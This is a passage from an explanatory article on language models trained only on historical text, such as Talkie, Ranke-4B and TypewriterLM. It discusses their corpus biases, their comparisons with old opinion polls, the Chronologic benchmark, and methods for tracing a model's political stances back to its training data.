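| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

Ranke-4B's developers, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, hope that such models will let historians measure attitudes from before opinion polls existed. Their paper *History LLMs* also reports a colleague's warning that these models depend on which documents survived and were later digitised.

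*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model whose training text came almost entirely (97.7%) from one collection of digitised books from Harvard's library, mostly published between 1800 and 1900. London court proceedings, which include the speech of ordinary people, make up 0.07%. The model's training population is therefore mainly nineteenth-century authors whose books a university library chose to keep, rather than a cross-section of the people alive in 1913.

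Researchers know what text these models were trained on, but for most of the period nobody surveyed the public, which is the opposite of the problem with modern models. Yakura and colleagues compared Talkie's moral judgements with the oldest Gallup polls on eight topics, including married women's paid work and the death penalty. The model's usual answer agreed with the poll's majority on five of the eight. Coin tosses would match at least five 36% of the time, and the polls date from the mid-1930s to 1969, by which time opinions could have changed. The comparison is too weak to support either a match or a mismatch. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't establish what people in 1930 believed.

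Users may assume that a model's views match those of the population whose writing it was trained on. In the same study, 121 people talked to Talkie and tried to predict its moral judgements. Afterwards, their average rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. Among people who did the same with GPT-5.5, it fell by only 0.15.

A better test would compare a model's answers with opinion polls from the years its training text covers. Gallup's polls began in 1935 and the training text for the latest version of Ranke-4B ends in 1946, so the two overlap by about ten years. A researcher would have to exclude questions whose results appeared in newspapers in the training text.

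Date-limited models are already useful for measuring how much the choice of training text matters. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* describes a twin of the date-limited model, trained on modern web text with the same design and amount of computation. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested both models on questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. A model scored when it gave the answer from the period a higher probability than the wrong or anachronistic ones.

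| Model | Filling gaps in old texts | Writing for a given setting | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base model | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Talkie, post-trained | 37.4% | 23.8% | 25.1% |
| Web-trained twin, base model | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |

The two base models differ mainly in their training text, so the text is the most likely cause of the gap between them. These questions mostly test language and knowledge. Asking the same two models moral and political questions would show how much a base model's opinions depend on its training text. This test would not require knowing the developers' views.

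Modern ideas can still get into a model trained on old text. Luo and colleagues note that Talkie correctly names the US president of 1936, six years after its training text ends. Talkie's post-training also used a modern AI judge. For TypewriterLM, they allowed only answers made from words in a pre-1913 source document, plus a short list of common function words. That keeps out modern vocabulary, but a modern model still helped choose which answers were good.

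### Tracing answers to documents

Researchers can also leave the training alone and look for a bias in the text, if the developer has published it. Ceron and colleagues did this by giving each collection of text a score on each policy issue:

stance of the text = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)

A policy with 600 documents for it and 200 against it gets a score of 0.5. Scores from OLMo 3's main pre-training text correlated at 0.92 with the base model's own stances. For Pythia the correlation was 0.66, with an uncertainty range from −0.09 to 0.93, so this evidence is very weak.

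It is also hard to tell which collection of pre-training text a model's stances came from, because the stances in different collections had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. If a model's stances have a correlation of 0.92 with its own training text, and that text has a correlation of 0.96 with another collection, then the model's correlation with the other collection must be at least 0.77, even though the model was never trained on it. The high correlations therefore show that the models lean the same way as web text, but not which documents are responsible. Ceron and colleagues say that their results don't establish a cause.

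The score also counts documents rather than people, so a thousand posts by one campaigner weigh as much as one post each by a thousand voters. A match between model and text is therefore no evidence that the model matches a majority of the writers. Ceron and colleagues mention similar work by Xu and colleagues on 32 US Supreme Court cases, which also found a strong link between models' positions and their training text. Court cases are promising because pollsters often ask the public about them, so researchers can compare the model, the text and the majority view on the same question.

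A search can also miss the cause altogether, as Gadhia and colleagues' count of gendered words did. Graham and colleagues' experiment suggests one reason, which is that examples about taxes may change a model's views on crime. Tracing works best when combined with an experiment. Waight and colleagues, for example, trained a model on the kind of state-scripted text they had found. A stronger test would be to remove the suspected documents, retrain the model from the beginning, and see whether the bias disappears. This is affordable for a small model, though expensive for a large one.
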